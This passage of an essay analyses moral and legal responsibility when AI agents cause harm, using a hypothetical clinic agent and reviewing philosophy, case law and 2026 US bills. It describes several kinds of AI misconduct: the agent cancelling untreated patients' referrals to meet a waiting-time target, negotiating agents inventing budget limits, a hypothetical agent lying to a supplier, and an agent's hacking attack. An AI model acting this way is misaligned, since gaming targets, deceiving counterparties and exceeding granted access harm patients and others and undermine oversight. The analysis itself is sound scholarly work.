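It is less obvious that a system can be independent enough to free its commander from blame but not independent enough to deserve blame itself. Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that this is possible. They make real choices that their commanders do not fully control, but they are too young to understand the moral significance of what they do.

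The example may work against Sparrow. Most people blame a massacre by child soldiers on the adults who armed the children and sent them to fight, partly because those adults knew that children could not exercise proper judgement. Sparrow would say that this holds commanders responsible for things they could not control. But the commander controlled the decision to use children, just as the drunk driver controlled the decision to drink. The same criticism applies to an officer who sends a machine into a village knowing that it cannot tell right from wrong.

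### Whether someone ought to be responsible

In one of Matthias's own examples, a harm is nobody's fault and this troubles nobody. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, with a 20-minute radio delay, when a sandstorm hides the ground ahead and the vehicle falls into a hole. People call this an accident, and society pays for it. The argument therefore needs a reason why harm by a learning system is different.

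Himmelreich defines the gap as a case where a system that can act but cannot be morally responsible does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. He notes that this definition also covers animals. When a bear kills a hiker, nobody is to blame, though a person who did the same would be. Yet hardly anyone sees a moral problem in the lack of someone to blame. The clinic's agent differs from the bear in that people built it, sold it and put it to work for their own benefit. That is a good reason to make them pay for its mistakes, but it doesn't show that they deserve blame for every one.

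Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a similar comparison with bridges, which *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses at length. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper precautions, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept AI systems on the same terms. The technology would have to reduce the total risk, keep each person's risk as low as possible, and have a failure rate as low as engineers can make it.

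Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes the hardest part of the problem is already solved. Engineers more or less agree on what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but nobody has settled it for AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also don't want engineers to settle it alone. They point out that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on what other doctors consider acceptable, because a profession's standards can serve its own interests. This is a sound objection to leaving the standard to developers, but it does not show that every harm must have a culprit once the public has agreed on a standard.

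Sparrow's reasons for requiring someone to be responsible are specific to war. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons whose killings typically leave nobody responsible, so a single blameless accident would not be enough reason to reject a type of weapon. The two patients at the clinic are also owed an explanation, but that and a prompt appointment might satisfy them.

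However, people often want more than an explanation. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) argues that victims look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and that they will often fail to find one as robots do more of the harm. Danaher thinks this "retribution gap" is much harder to close than gaps in legal liability. An insurer can pay for a broken leg caused by a robot, but it doesn't deserve to be punished for the injury.

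One danger is that people will punish whoever is nearest. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the operator in the car but not the company. In a city near Phoenix, people threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation, although the vans belonged to a different company, Waymo. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI system more than its user when the system had chosen to commit the crime, so some people may direct their anger at the machine.

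None of this shows that someone deserves punishment. List's hurricane example illustrates that people's need for a culprit does not mean there is one. The retribution gap gives society a reason to prepare for angry victims, perhaps with a public inquiry or an apology, but it only weakly supports the claim that someone ought to be to blame.

In a 2022 paper, Danaher went further and argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome when we face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody or sacrifices something important. A doctor with one intensive care bed and two patients who need it may do everything right and still feel guilty for years. People cope by pretending the choice wasn't tragic, by making it themselves and living with the guilt, or by passing it to someone else. Passing it to another person only moves the burden, but a machine can make the choice without suffering.

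The argument is humane but applies to fewer cases than it might seem to. Whoever writes the machine's rules still has to decide which patients get priority, and so still faces part of the tragic choice. Doctors who no longer feel the loss may also stop campaigning for a second bed. And most harms caused by AI agents are not tragic in Danaher's sense. The clinic's agent could have met its target by having both patients treated, so a responsibility gap there would not have spared anyone a dilemma.

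### Four gaps

So far the argument has been about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think blame is only one of four things that can go missing when organisations use AI.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might appear at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody could have foreseen the cancellations |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | The manager cannot tell the two patients why the agent chose them |
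| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decisions to citizens | A health authority uses the agent, and the supplier keeps its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they must prevent harm, and who can and will do so | The developer's engineers assume that patient safety is the clinic's job |

The causes also differ. Technology partly causes the first two, since even a system's designers may be unable to say how it reached a decision. Public accountability can disappear for purely organisational reasons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on American states that hired private contractors to automate their welfare systems. When the software made mistakes, some of the contractors could not or would not explain them. Active responsibility can be missing even when the technology is well understood. One of the paper's examples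 is a technology manager who sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy and well-being is somebody else's job.

Closing one gap may leave the others open. Suppose the clinic's agent keeps a perfect log, and the manager can show the two patients each step that led to the cancellations. That closes the gap in moral accountability. But being able to explain a decision afterwards doesn't mean anyone could have predicted it, so there may still be nobody to blame. Now suppose the agent keeps no log, but the manager knew it was unpredictable and used it anyway. She is to blame, but she can't tell the patients why they lost their places. A compensation fund would pay the patients in either case, but it wouldn't explain the cancellations or identify anyone to blame. If the fund meant that developers paid little for the harm their agents caused, it could even weaken their motive to prevent it.

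The gaps also affect one another. If the clinic trains its managers to understand the agent's limits and makes them responsible for working within them, it strengthens active responsibility. It also removes an excuse, because a trained manager can no longer claim that she didn't know the limits. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. The manager is to blame even if the vehicle is still opaque.

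Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which they define by two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. The second, "tracing", is a design requirement related to the philosophical idea of the same name. For each important action of the system, at least one person must understand what the system can and cannot do, and know that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

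The clinic fails the tracking condition because the patients' need for treatment did not affect what happened. It passes the tracing condition only if someone there knew that the agent could cancel referrals and accepted responsibility for its edits. Neither condition requires a human to approve every step. A rule that blocks the agent from removing an untreated patient would make the arrangement respond to the patients' need, even if nobody was monitoring the agent.

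An organisation could meet the tracing condition on paper by training a junior employee, giving her the title of "responsible person" and leaving the real decisions to others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci require the responsible person to have the capacity to do the job, which should include the authority to change the system's permissions or stop it.

### Taking responsibility without fault

Even good design will not prevent every surprise, so several philosophers have asked what can happen after a harm for which nobody is to blame.

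Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. As Popa reports, he rejects the assumption, shared by optimists and pessimists about technology, that technology poses a special problem for existing moral practices. Tigard regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of cases. This fits much of what people would do at the clinic, such as finding out where the decision came from, asking for an explanation, correcting the agent and watching it more closely. Popa agrees that the way AI systems work does not by itself create a gap.

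Tigard's position convincingly describes what people could do, but it is less convincing as a reply to someone who wants a person to blame. The two patients could watch the clinic correct its agent and still feel that nobody had answered for what happened to them. The fourth premise raises the question of whether they are missing something they are owed, and pointing out that the practice is flexible doesn't settle it.

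Others accept that there are gaps and want people to volunteer to fill them. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing would agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, in return for the prestige of the office. Ministers in some countries already accept something like this when they resign over departmental failures they knew nothing about.

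Maximilian Kiener objected to this proposal in 2022. On his reading, Champagne and Tonkens have the commander accept blame and punishment for wrongs she did not commit. But a person probably cannot come to deserve blame just by agreeing to it. For example, a mother who offers to go to prison in place of her son does not become guilty of his burglary.

Kiener proposes that people take on answerability instead. By saying "I will answer for this", a person acquires a duty to explain the harm to the victims and respond to their complaints, much as they would acquire a duty by making a promise. Unlike the blank cheque, this can also happen after the harm. The clinic's manager could do it on the morning she finds the cancellations, even if she could not have foreseen them. But under any voluntary scheme, the people best able to answer may not volunteer. A developer's legal department, for example,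 may well advise staff to say nothing.

In 2022, Trystan Goetze tried to explain why some people ought to volunteer to take responsibility. People often feel that they have to answer for the conduct of those close to them. Parents apologise when their small child breaks a neighbour's window, even if they were watching as carefully as anyone could expect. They needn't think they did anything wrong, but it would be strange for them to say that the window had nothing to do with them. Goetze calls this relationship "moral entanglement" and thinks computing professionals have a similar one with the systems they create.

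The comparison with parents fits some developers better than others. An engineer who spent three years shaping how a model behaves may well feel towards it somewhat as a parent does towards a child, but it is less clear that someone who fixed one bug in its billing software should. Parents also know their few children well, while a developer's model may be running in thousands of clinics at once, and an apology for each mistake would soon mean very little. A large developer would have to take responsibility mainly by investigating complaints, repairing the damage and changing the model.

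### The clinic, with and without a warning

Suppose the developer states in the handbook that the agent, when given a numerical target, sometimes removes records instead of doing the work they represent. The manager reads this but still sets the 14-day target, lets the agent edit referrals, and leaves the approval step switched off because it slows things down. The agent then cancels the two referrals.

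The first premise, on any reasonable reading, does not rule out blaming her, because she could have switched on the approval step and knew about this very type of error. The second premise is false in her case. She did not know which patients would suffer, but a driver who speeds past a school is culpable without knowing which child he might hit. There is no gap in culpability, and her blame can be traced directly to the day she set the target.

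Sparrow's view implies that the warning also clears the developer, because anyone who uses a system with a known limitation takes on responsibility for it. That seems right if the developer described the fault clearly and could not have fixed it. It seems wrong if the developer could have stopped the agent from deleting records with an afternoon's work, or if the warning was deep in a long handbook. Blaming the manager fully does not reduce the blame the developer deserves, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

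Another manager receives no warning. She tries the agent on bookings for a month, reads a sample of its edits and finds nothing wrong. She doesn't follow AI research, and nobody in her position would be expected to. When the agent cancels the referrals, she is surprised. She controlled whether the agent ran, but she lacked the knowledge that blame requires, and there was no earlier choice where she should have known better.

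This still doesn't establish a gap, because the second premise covers every human and she is only one of them.

| What people knew before the cancellations | Who deserves blame | Gap in culpability? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knew of the risk and warned the manager | The manager, and possibly the developer | No |
| The developer knew of the risk and kept quiet | The developer | No |
| Nobody knew, because the developer skipped an obvious test | The developer | No |
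| Nobody knew, although everyone had tested with care | Nobody | Only if someone ought to be to blame |

Only the case in the last row meets the first three premises. It resembles the collapse of a well-built bridge. Whether to call it a gap or an accident depends on the fourth premise. I think "accident" is the better word, as long as the clinic was right to use the agent at all and somebody restores the two referrals. The manager also has to explain to the patients what happened. If she refuses, or leaves the cancellations in place, she deserves blame for that, even if she was blameless until then.

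It is also becoming harder for a case to qualify for the last row. When Matthias wrote in 2004, a developer could honestly say that nobody had expected a learning system to meet its target by a forbidden shortcut. METR, AISI and Vaid have since published detailed accounts of agents doing this, and the Hugging Face attack was reported worldwide. A developer that sold the clinic's agent in late 2026 without checking what it does to a waiting list would belong in the third row. New models will still surprise careful people, but once one clinic has reported such a cancellation, the developer and every clinic that reads the report have been warned.

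## How the law assigns liability when no one intended the harm

The patients whose referrals the clinic's agent cancelled may have a claim for compensation even if nobody deserves blame. Courts sometimes impose liability on parties that meant no harm and took every sensible precaution. If one patient's condition got much worse before anyone restored her referral, she would have four main ways to seek compensation.

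| Route | What she has to prove | Who pays | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional wrong | Someone meant to harm her, or was practically certain of it | That person, and often their employer | The manager meant only to lower an average |
| Vicarious liability | An employee wronged her in the course of the job | The clinic | The agent is not an employee and has no legal duties to breach |
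| Negligence | Someone who owed her reasonable care fell short, and this caused a foreseeable kind of harm | The clinic, the developer or both | Everyone was careful, or she cannot show that earlier treatment would have helped |
| Product liability | The agent was defective, and the defect injured her | The developer | The court does not count the software as a product, or as defective |

She can try several of these at once. In many places, if a court holds both the clinic and the developer liable, she can collect the full sum from either and leave them to divide the cost. The developer's contract may cap what it owes the clinic, but the cap does not bind a patient who never signed the contract.

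### Intent that courts infer or impute

Nobody can observe an intention directly, so courts infer it from conduct. They also impute it, treating a party as having an intention it may not have had. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man signed a paper selling his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. American courts treat anyone who is substantially certain that an act will injure someone as having intended the injury. They also convict companies by imputing an employee's state of mind to the company, or by combining what several employees knew.

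In their 2026 article *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay conclude from such cases that the law uses intent for several purposes. Contract law uses it to separate binding promises from jokes, criminal law to grade blame, and tort law to identify conduct that justifies wider liability, fewer defences and punitive damages.

This route would not make the clinic's manager liable, because even a manager who had read in the handbook that the agent sometimes removes records would fall well short of substantial certainty. The patient could ask the court to impute an intention to the agent, but she would recover damages only if the court also held the clinic or the developer liable for the agent's actions.

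### Replacing a clerk with software

If a clerk had carelessly cancelled the referrals, the clinic would probably be vicariously liable, even if it had chosen, trained and supervised the clerk well.

The same claim runs into two problems when the agent is software. First, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. A "person" here must be able to hold rights and owe obligations, and according to one of the book's comments, computer programs are only instruments of the people who use them. Second, an employer can be vicariously liable only for a wrong that someone else committed. If the software owes the patient no duty, it cannot breach one, so she has to prove that the clinic itself was careless. A clinic that replaces its clerk with software may therefore owe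 its patients less than before, which is hard to defend.

English law has a stricter rule for schools and hospitals, but the rule has the same weakness. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority could be liable for a pupil's brain injury in a swimming lesson run by an outside contractor, because the authority kept its duty of care when it delegated the lesson. The patient could argue that the clinic likewise kept its duty to her when it delegated its waiting list. However, the rule applies only if the contractor was negligent, and it is unclear what negligence would mean for a program.

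Gervais and Nay would apply the rule of employer liability to AI systems, which they treat as "non-personal agents" whose conduct courts can attribute to the people and organisations behind them. In their view, a principal who delegates discretion bears the risk of how the delegate uses it, so a broad instruction to an AI agent works like a broad job description. This is sensible policy, but it extends the rule to something that is not an employee, and a court could decline to do so.

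In contract law, American statutes already recognise agreements made by "electronic agents", even if no human looked at the terms. If the clinic's agent had booked a surgeon for six extra Saturdays, the clinic would normally have to pay her, as long as it had authorised the agent to make bookings of that type or had given her good reason to think it had.

Companies have tried to avoid liability for their software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said that passengers could apply for the reduction after the trip, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), the tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it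 called "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision binds no other court. It also rests on the airline's own carelessness, so it does not settle what happens when a careful company's chatbot makes a mistake.

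German courts have heard similar cases, including one about Google's AI summaries in June 2026. In a February 2024 case, a business information service had wrongly published that a company was about to lose its place on the commercial register for lack of assets. The service pointed out that the process was fully automated. The regional court in Kiel ruled against the service, partly because it had deliberately chosen to use the software.

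A California statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that other people were at fault. A Californian clinic could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose to cancel the referrals, but it could argue that nobody would have expected the agent to do so.

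### Negligence and the unexpected path

The main dispute in a negligence claim is therefore likely to be whether the harm was foreseeable. The clinic owes its patients reasonable care. The patient would say the clinic should have required approval for removals from the waiting list or tried the agent on last year's list. She would also say the developer should have tested what the agent does when someone gives it a numerical target.

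Courts generally ask whether a careful person would have foreseen the kind of harm that happened. The exact way it happened matters less. In a Scottish case that reached the House of Lords in 1963, Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The Post Office was liable, because burns were the obvious danger of leaving lamps near children.

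A year later, the English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result on rather similar facts. A factory worker knocked a lid into a vat of very hot liquid. Everyone knew that a splash could burn people, but nobody was splashed. A minute or two later, the lid reacted chemically with the liquid, which erupted and burned a man named Doughty. His claim failed because the court treated an eruption as a different kind of danger from a splash.

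The clinic's lawyer would rely on Doughty's case and argue that removing patients to improve an average is a different kind of danger from deleting an appointment by mistake, which any software that edits appointments may do. The patient would answer that her harm was the same either way, since she lost her place and went without treatment. She could add that requiring a nurse to approve removals would have caught both kinds of deletion. This is a good argument, because a defendant who neglected an obvious precaution against one danger can hardly object to paying for harm from another that the same precaution would have prevented. The same argument would have won Doughty his case, which many lawyers find hard to reconcile with the boy's.

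Even if the patient proves carelessness, she may lose on causation. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by nine months. His chance of surviving for ten years fell from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two because, with only a 42% chance at the start, he could not show that prompt treatment would probably have cured him. The clinic's patient would face the same problem in England if her chances had been below half when the agent removed her. Some American states would compensate her for the lost chance.

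### Objective standards for risky agents

Negligence does not depend on what anyone intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose using such standards for AI in general, because many legal rules require a guilty state of mind. If software has none, a company might escape those rules by letting software do the work.

Under one proposal, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a rule requires a human to have acted knowingly, recklessly or on purpose, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Existing higher standards would still apply, so a company that uses AI to manage clients' savings would owe them the same strict loyalty and care as a human adviser.

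Ayres and Balkin also explain why lawmakers protect people who lack a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a person accused of making threats had some awareness of how others would take them. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear of breaking the law by accident. Software has no such fear and no liberty to lose, but the people who run it do. A small newspaper that uses AI to summarise court records might drop the service if one wrong summary could ruin it, and readers would lose a useful source of information.

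They think a language model that makes false and damaging statements is more like a defectively designed product than a careless journalist, because it does not investigate anything before it answers. The company that trains a model, the one that adapts it and the one that offers it to the public would each owe a duty suited to its role. These duties include choosing training material carefully, testing, filtering and fixing new problems as they appear. A warning would not excuse a careless design, so the line in the handbook might not protect the developer of the clinic's agent.

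A reasonableness standard can still leave a victim without compensation. Ayres and Balkin mention the radio host Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT warns users about mistakes, the journalist had not believed the statement, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

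### When to treat conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay think that saying AI systems have no intentions concedes too much. Courts already attribute intentions to companies, so in their view a court can do the same for an AI system's conduct without deciding whether it has a mind. The system would get no rights, and liability would always fall on a human or an organisation. They also think that whether an act counts as intentional should depend on the legal question, so a court could treat the same act as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial.

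They support this with two experiments on whether AI agents show the signs from which courts infer human intent. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the researchers removed files, broke permissions, created network port conflicts and corrupted settings halfway through. In 50 trials, the agent almost never just repeated a failed command, and it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It succeeded more often when all four problems occurred together than when there were few, apparently because it abandoned its first approach and tried another.

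In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions. One had instructions to keep the cost low and obtain the source code, and the other to earn as much as possible and protect its intellectual property. They reached a deal every time, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and added terms that nobody had given them. They also bluffed, inventing budget limits and citing costs that appeared nowhere in their instructions.

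Gervais and Nay say that the experiments cover only some kinds of behaviour under controlled conditions and do not prove consciousness or moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the first evaluation, with little human steering. They present this as another example of the gap between human direction and what AI systems do, but it weakens the evidence, because an AI system helped judge whether AI systems had behaved purposefully. The samples are also small, so even with no changes of goal in 50 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

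Persistence is also a limited test. Working on a server for an hour shows that an agent is pursuing the task, but not which effects of its work it is aiming at. Ward and colleagues' counterfactual test addresses that question, which matters more at the clinic.

Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh five factors.

| Factor | At the clinic |
|---|---|
| Autonomy: the system chose its own means | Yes |
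| Persistence: it kept to the goal despite obstacles | Unknown, since nothing got in its way |
| Induced reliance: its design led people to trust it | The manager perhaps, but the patients did not know it existed |
| Opacity: nobody can reconstruct why it acted | Depends on the agent's records |
| Context: a high-risk field or vulnerable people | Yes |

The first two are evidence of purpose, but the last two are reasons to make somebody pay, since being hard to understand or working in a hospital does not make a system more purposeful. Using the last two to find intent fits the article's view that legal intent is a tool, but a court could then decide who should pay and call the act intentional afterward. A judge who wants to protect patients could do so more openly by imposing a stricter duty on clinics.

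The two proposals differ less than they seem to, because Ayres and Balkin also let courts ascribe intentions to software. The difference shows in cases about dishonesty. Suppose the clinic's agent negotiates with a supplier and invents a lower quote from a rival. If an employee had told that lie to get a discount, the clinic would be liable, however carefully it had trained him. If the court asks only whether the clinic and the developer acted reasonably, the supplier may get nothing, although Ayres and Balkin insist that nobody should owe less by replacing a person with software. Presuming that the agent intended to deceive, as Gervais and Nay recommend, fixes this. Imputed intent is therefore useful where the wrong consists of lying, but it adds little for the harm at the clinic, which negligence already covers.

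### Defective products

Product liability comes closest to holding a developer liable without fault. Under American law, a maker is liable for harm caused by a manufacturing flaw in a single unit, even if it took every care. Copies of software rarely differ from one another, however, so someone harmed by the software would have to challenge its design. In many states, that means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which brings back much of the argument about whether the developer took reasonable care.

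A plaintiff suing under product liability law would first have to persuade the court that the agent is a product. American courts long treated software as information or as a service. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. In 2020 another federal appeals court reached the same conclusion about a risk score that judges used when deciding whom to release before trial.

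That has begun to change for consumer software. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed the product claims that concerned the app's design to proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Gervais and Nay think it mattered that the company had sold the chatbot to a mass market, whereas the risk score went to professionals. That distinction works against the patient in the clinic example, because the developer sold the agent to an organisation.

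An injured person would have an easier time in the European Union. A new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The injured person would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the court considers its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after sale when judging this.

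The directive also makes her case easier to prove. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not the loss of an appointment alone. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for data they use professionally, so a European company in PocketOS's position would get nothing under the directive. In most countries, the developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

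The directive applies to makers and sellers, so it would not normally cover the clinic unless the clinic had substantially modified the agent. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped her sue the clinic by letting courts presume in some negligence cases that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European patients who sue a clinic therefore depend on national negligence law.

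### Crime

Most serious criminal offences require a guilty mind, not just a harm, and nobody at the clinic meant the patient to go untreated. Stanciuc reports a warning from the law professor Gabriel Weil that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

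Recklessness may be the only state of mind that fits. Under the Model Penal Code, the basis of many American states' criminal law, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay point out that this shifts attention from the moment of harm to the decision to deploy the system, and that the person need not have expected the exact mechanism. The code also makes it an offence to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if no injury follows. A manager who had read the warning, knew that some people on the list had cancer and still turned off the approval step might be guilty of this offence, but a manager who had never heard of the problem would not be.

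Published tests of AI agents make it harder to claim ignorance of the danger. They are stronger evidence of negligence than of recklessness, because a test that a manager never read shows what she should have known, not what she did know. A test is stronger evidence against a developer that ran it. American courts can also combine what a company's employees knew, so a developer might be reckless even if one team saw the danger and another released the product.

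People who avoid finding out are a harder case. American courts treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. English law can be more lenient. In 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction of Honey Rose, an optometrist who had failed to look properly at images of a boy's eyes that showed signs of dangerous fluid build-up. The boy died five months later. The court held that jurors must judge whether an obvious risk of death was foreseeable from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had done her job. A manager who never opened the agent's log could rely on that ruling if a patient died, though her employer might still have to pay the family.

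Gervais and Nay want criminal law to remain a last resort. A conviction means that someone did wrong, and it would lose some of that meaning if courts convicted people for whatever their software did.

### The American federal position in late 2026

The United States has no general federal statute that assigns liability when an AI agent causes harm. President Trump's administration prefers existing law to new rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress in September, "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable".

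Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar view on 25 September. Ferguson said it was too early for new laws and accused companies of trying to avoid liability by describing agents as if they were people. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. That is right when the user asks for the harm, but it helps less with the clinic or the Hugging Face attack, where the software did something nobody had asked for.

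The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent, and it has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Two years earlier, Ferguson objected when the FTC penalised the maker of a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, warning that such cases could discourage innovation. The FTC cancelled its order against the company in 2025. Victims may gain little from FTC cases because in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the agency's main way of getting their money back. State governments can bring similar claims, as California has done against OpenAI.

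The need to prove intent causes the most difficulty in hacking cases. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who "intentionally access" a computer without permission, and no human intended the break-in at Hugging Face. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that this requirement could limit such laws because legislators had written them for human offenders. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm thought state negligence law and the FTC's powers could address much of the problem, but also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

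The bills in Congress differ mainly in what a victim or prosecutor would have to prove.

- The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced it, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not taken reasonable precautions. Both could face criminal as well as civil penalties.
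- The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports. Stanciuc adds that developers would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care.
- The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.
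- Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require agents to act in their user's best interest, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).

The hacking bill would not help the clinic's patient, since the clinic had given its agent access to the list. Warner's bill would not help her much either, because the agent's user was the clinic, not the patient. The AI LEAD Act would remove her first obstacle in a product claim, and Trahan's draft could remove the need to prove carelessness. The Hawley–Murphy bill goes further than it first appears to, because it would make negligence a crime, which legislators do not often do, by covering developers that only "should have known" about a danger.

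None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would instead stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." Courts would have to decide whether this ban covers a statute like AB 316, which applies to people who use AI as well as those who develop it.

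### Whether strict liability costs too much

Strict liability means having to pay for harm even without being at fault. Legal systems already impose it on people who keep wild animals or use explosives. The main argument for applying it to AI is that it covers cases where everyone was careful and somebody still got hurt. Critics say it would make AI more expensive and discourage useful work.

The clinic example shows when they are right. Suppose the agent saves the clinic £2,500 a year but, unsupervised, would cause patients an average of £6,000 of harm. Having a nurse approve every removal costs £2,000 and reduces the harm to £1,000. Leaving out the nurse would be negligent, because she prevents £5,000 of harm for £2,000. Under a negligence rule, the clinic therefore pays for the nurse, and the patients bear the remaining £1,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the clinic pays for that harm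 too.

| Benefit of the agent to patients | Clinic's gain under negligence | Clinic's gain under strict liability | Gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £500 | −£500 | −£500 |
| £1,500 from shorter waits | £500 | −£500 | £1,000 |

In the first row, the agent does more harm than good. The clinic would still use it under a negligence rule, but not under strict liability. The economist Steven Shavell argued for strict liability on this basis in 1980, because negligence gives people a reason to be careful but not to ask whether the activity is worth doing. In the second row, the agent does more good than harm, but strict liability still stops the clinic from using it, because the clinic pays for the harm to patients and nobody pays it for the benefit. Critics are therefore right about uses of AI that mostly help people other than those who pay for them, which may include a good deal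 of medicine and research.

Defenders of strict liability can reply that a negligence rule leaves the cost of injuries with patients, who know less about the agent than the developer does and cannot change its design. If a useful service can't afford to pay for the injuries it causes, the government can subsidise it, which is fairer than leaving the cost with whoever happens to get hurt. A developer can also spread the cost over thousands of customers through its price or insurance. Insurance works less well if one fault in a popular model affects every clinic using it at once, since insurers rely on most customers not claiming at the same time.

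Always making one party pay can also make the other less careful. The clinic has less reason to keep the approval step switched on if the developer always pays, and the developer has less reason to fix the agent if the clinic always does. Courts can address this by letting whoever paid the patient recover part of the money from another party that was careless.

In the 1980s, lawsuits over injuries from childhood vaccines drove several manufacturers out of the US market, and officials feared shortages. In 1986 Congress created a fund that pays injured children without requiring proof of fault, and financed it with a small tax on each dose. Gervais and Nay suggest pooled funds and compulsory insurance for AI on similar grounds. A fund would pay the clinic's patient sooner than a lawsuit, but a flat tax costs a careful developer as much as a careless one. To keep the incentive to build safer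 agents, the government would have to charge developers according to how much harm their systems cause.

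## Accountability: who must explain, to whom, and with what consequences

Accountability is the duty to answer questions like those the clinic's patient might ask: why she lost her appointment, who let software remove people from the waiting list, whether it removed anyone else and what the clinic has changed since. A compensation fund could pay her without anyone answering them.

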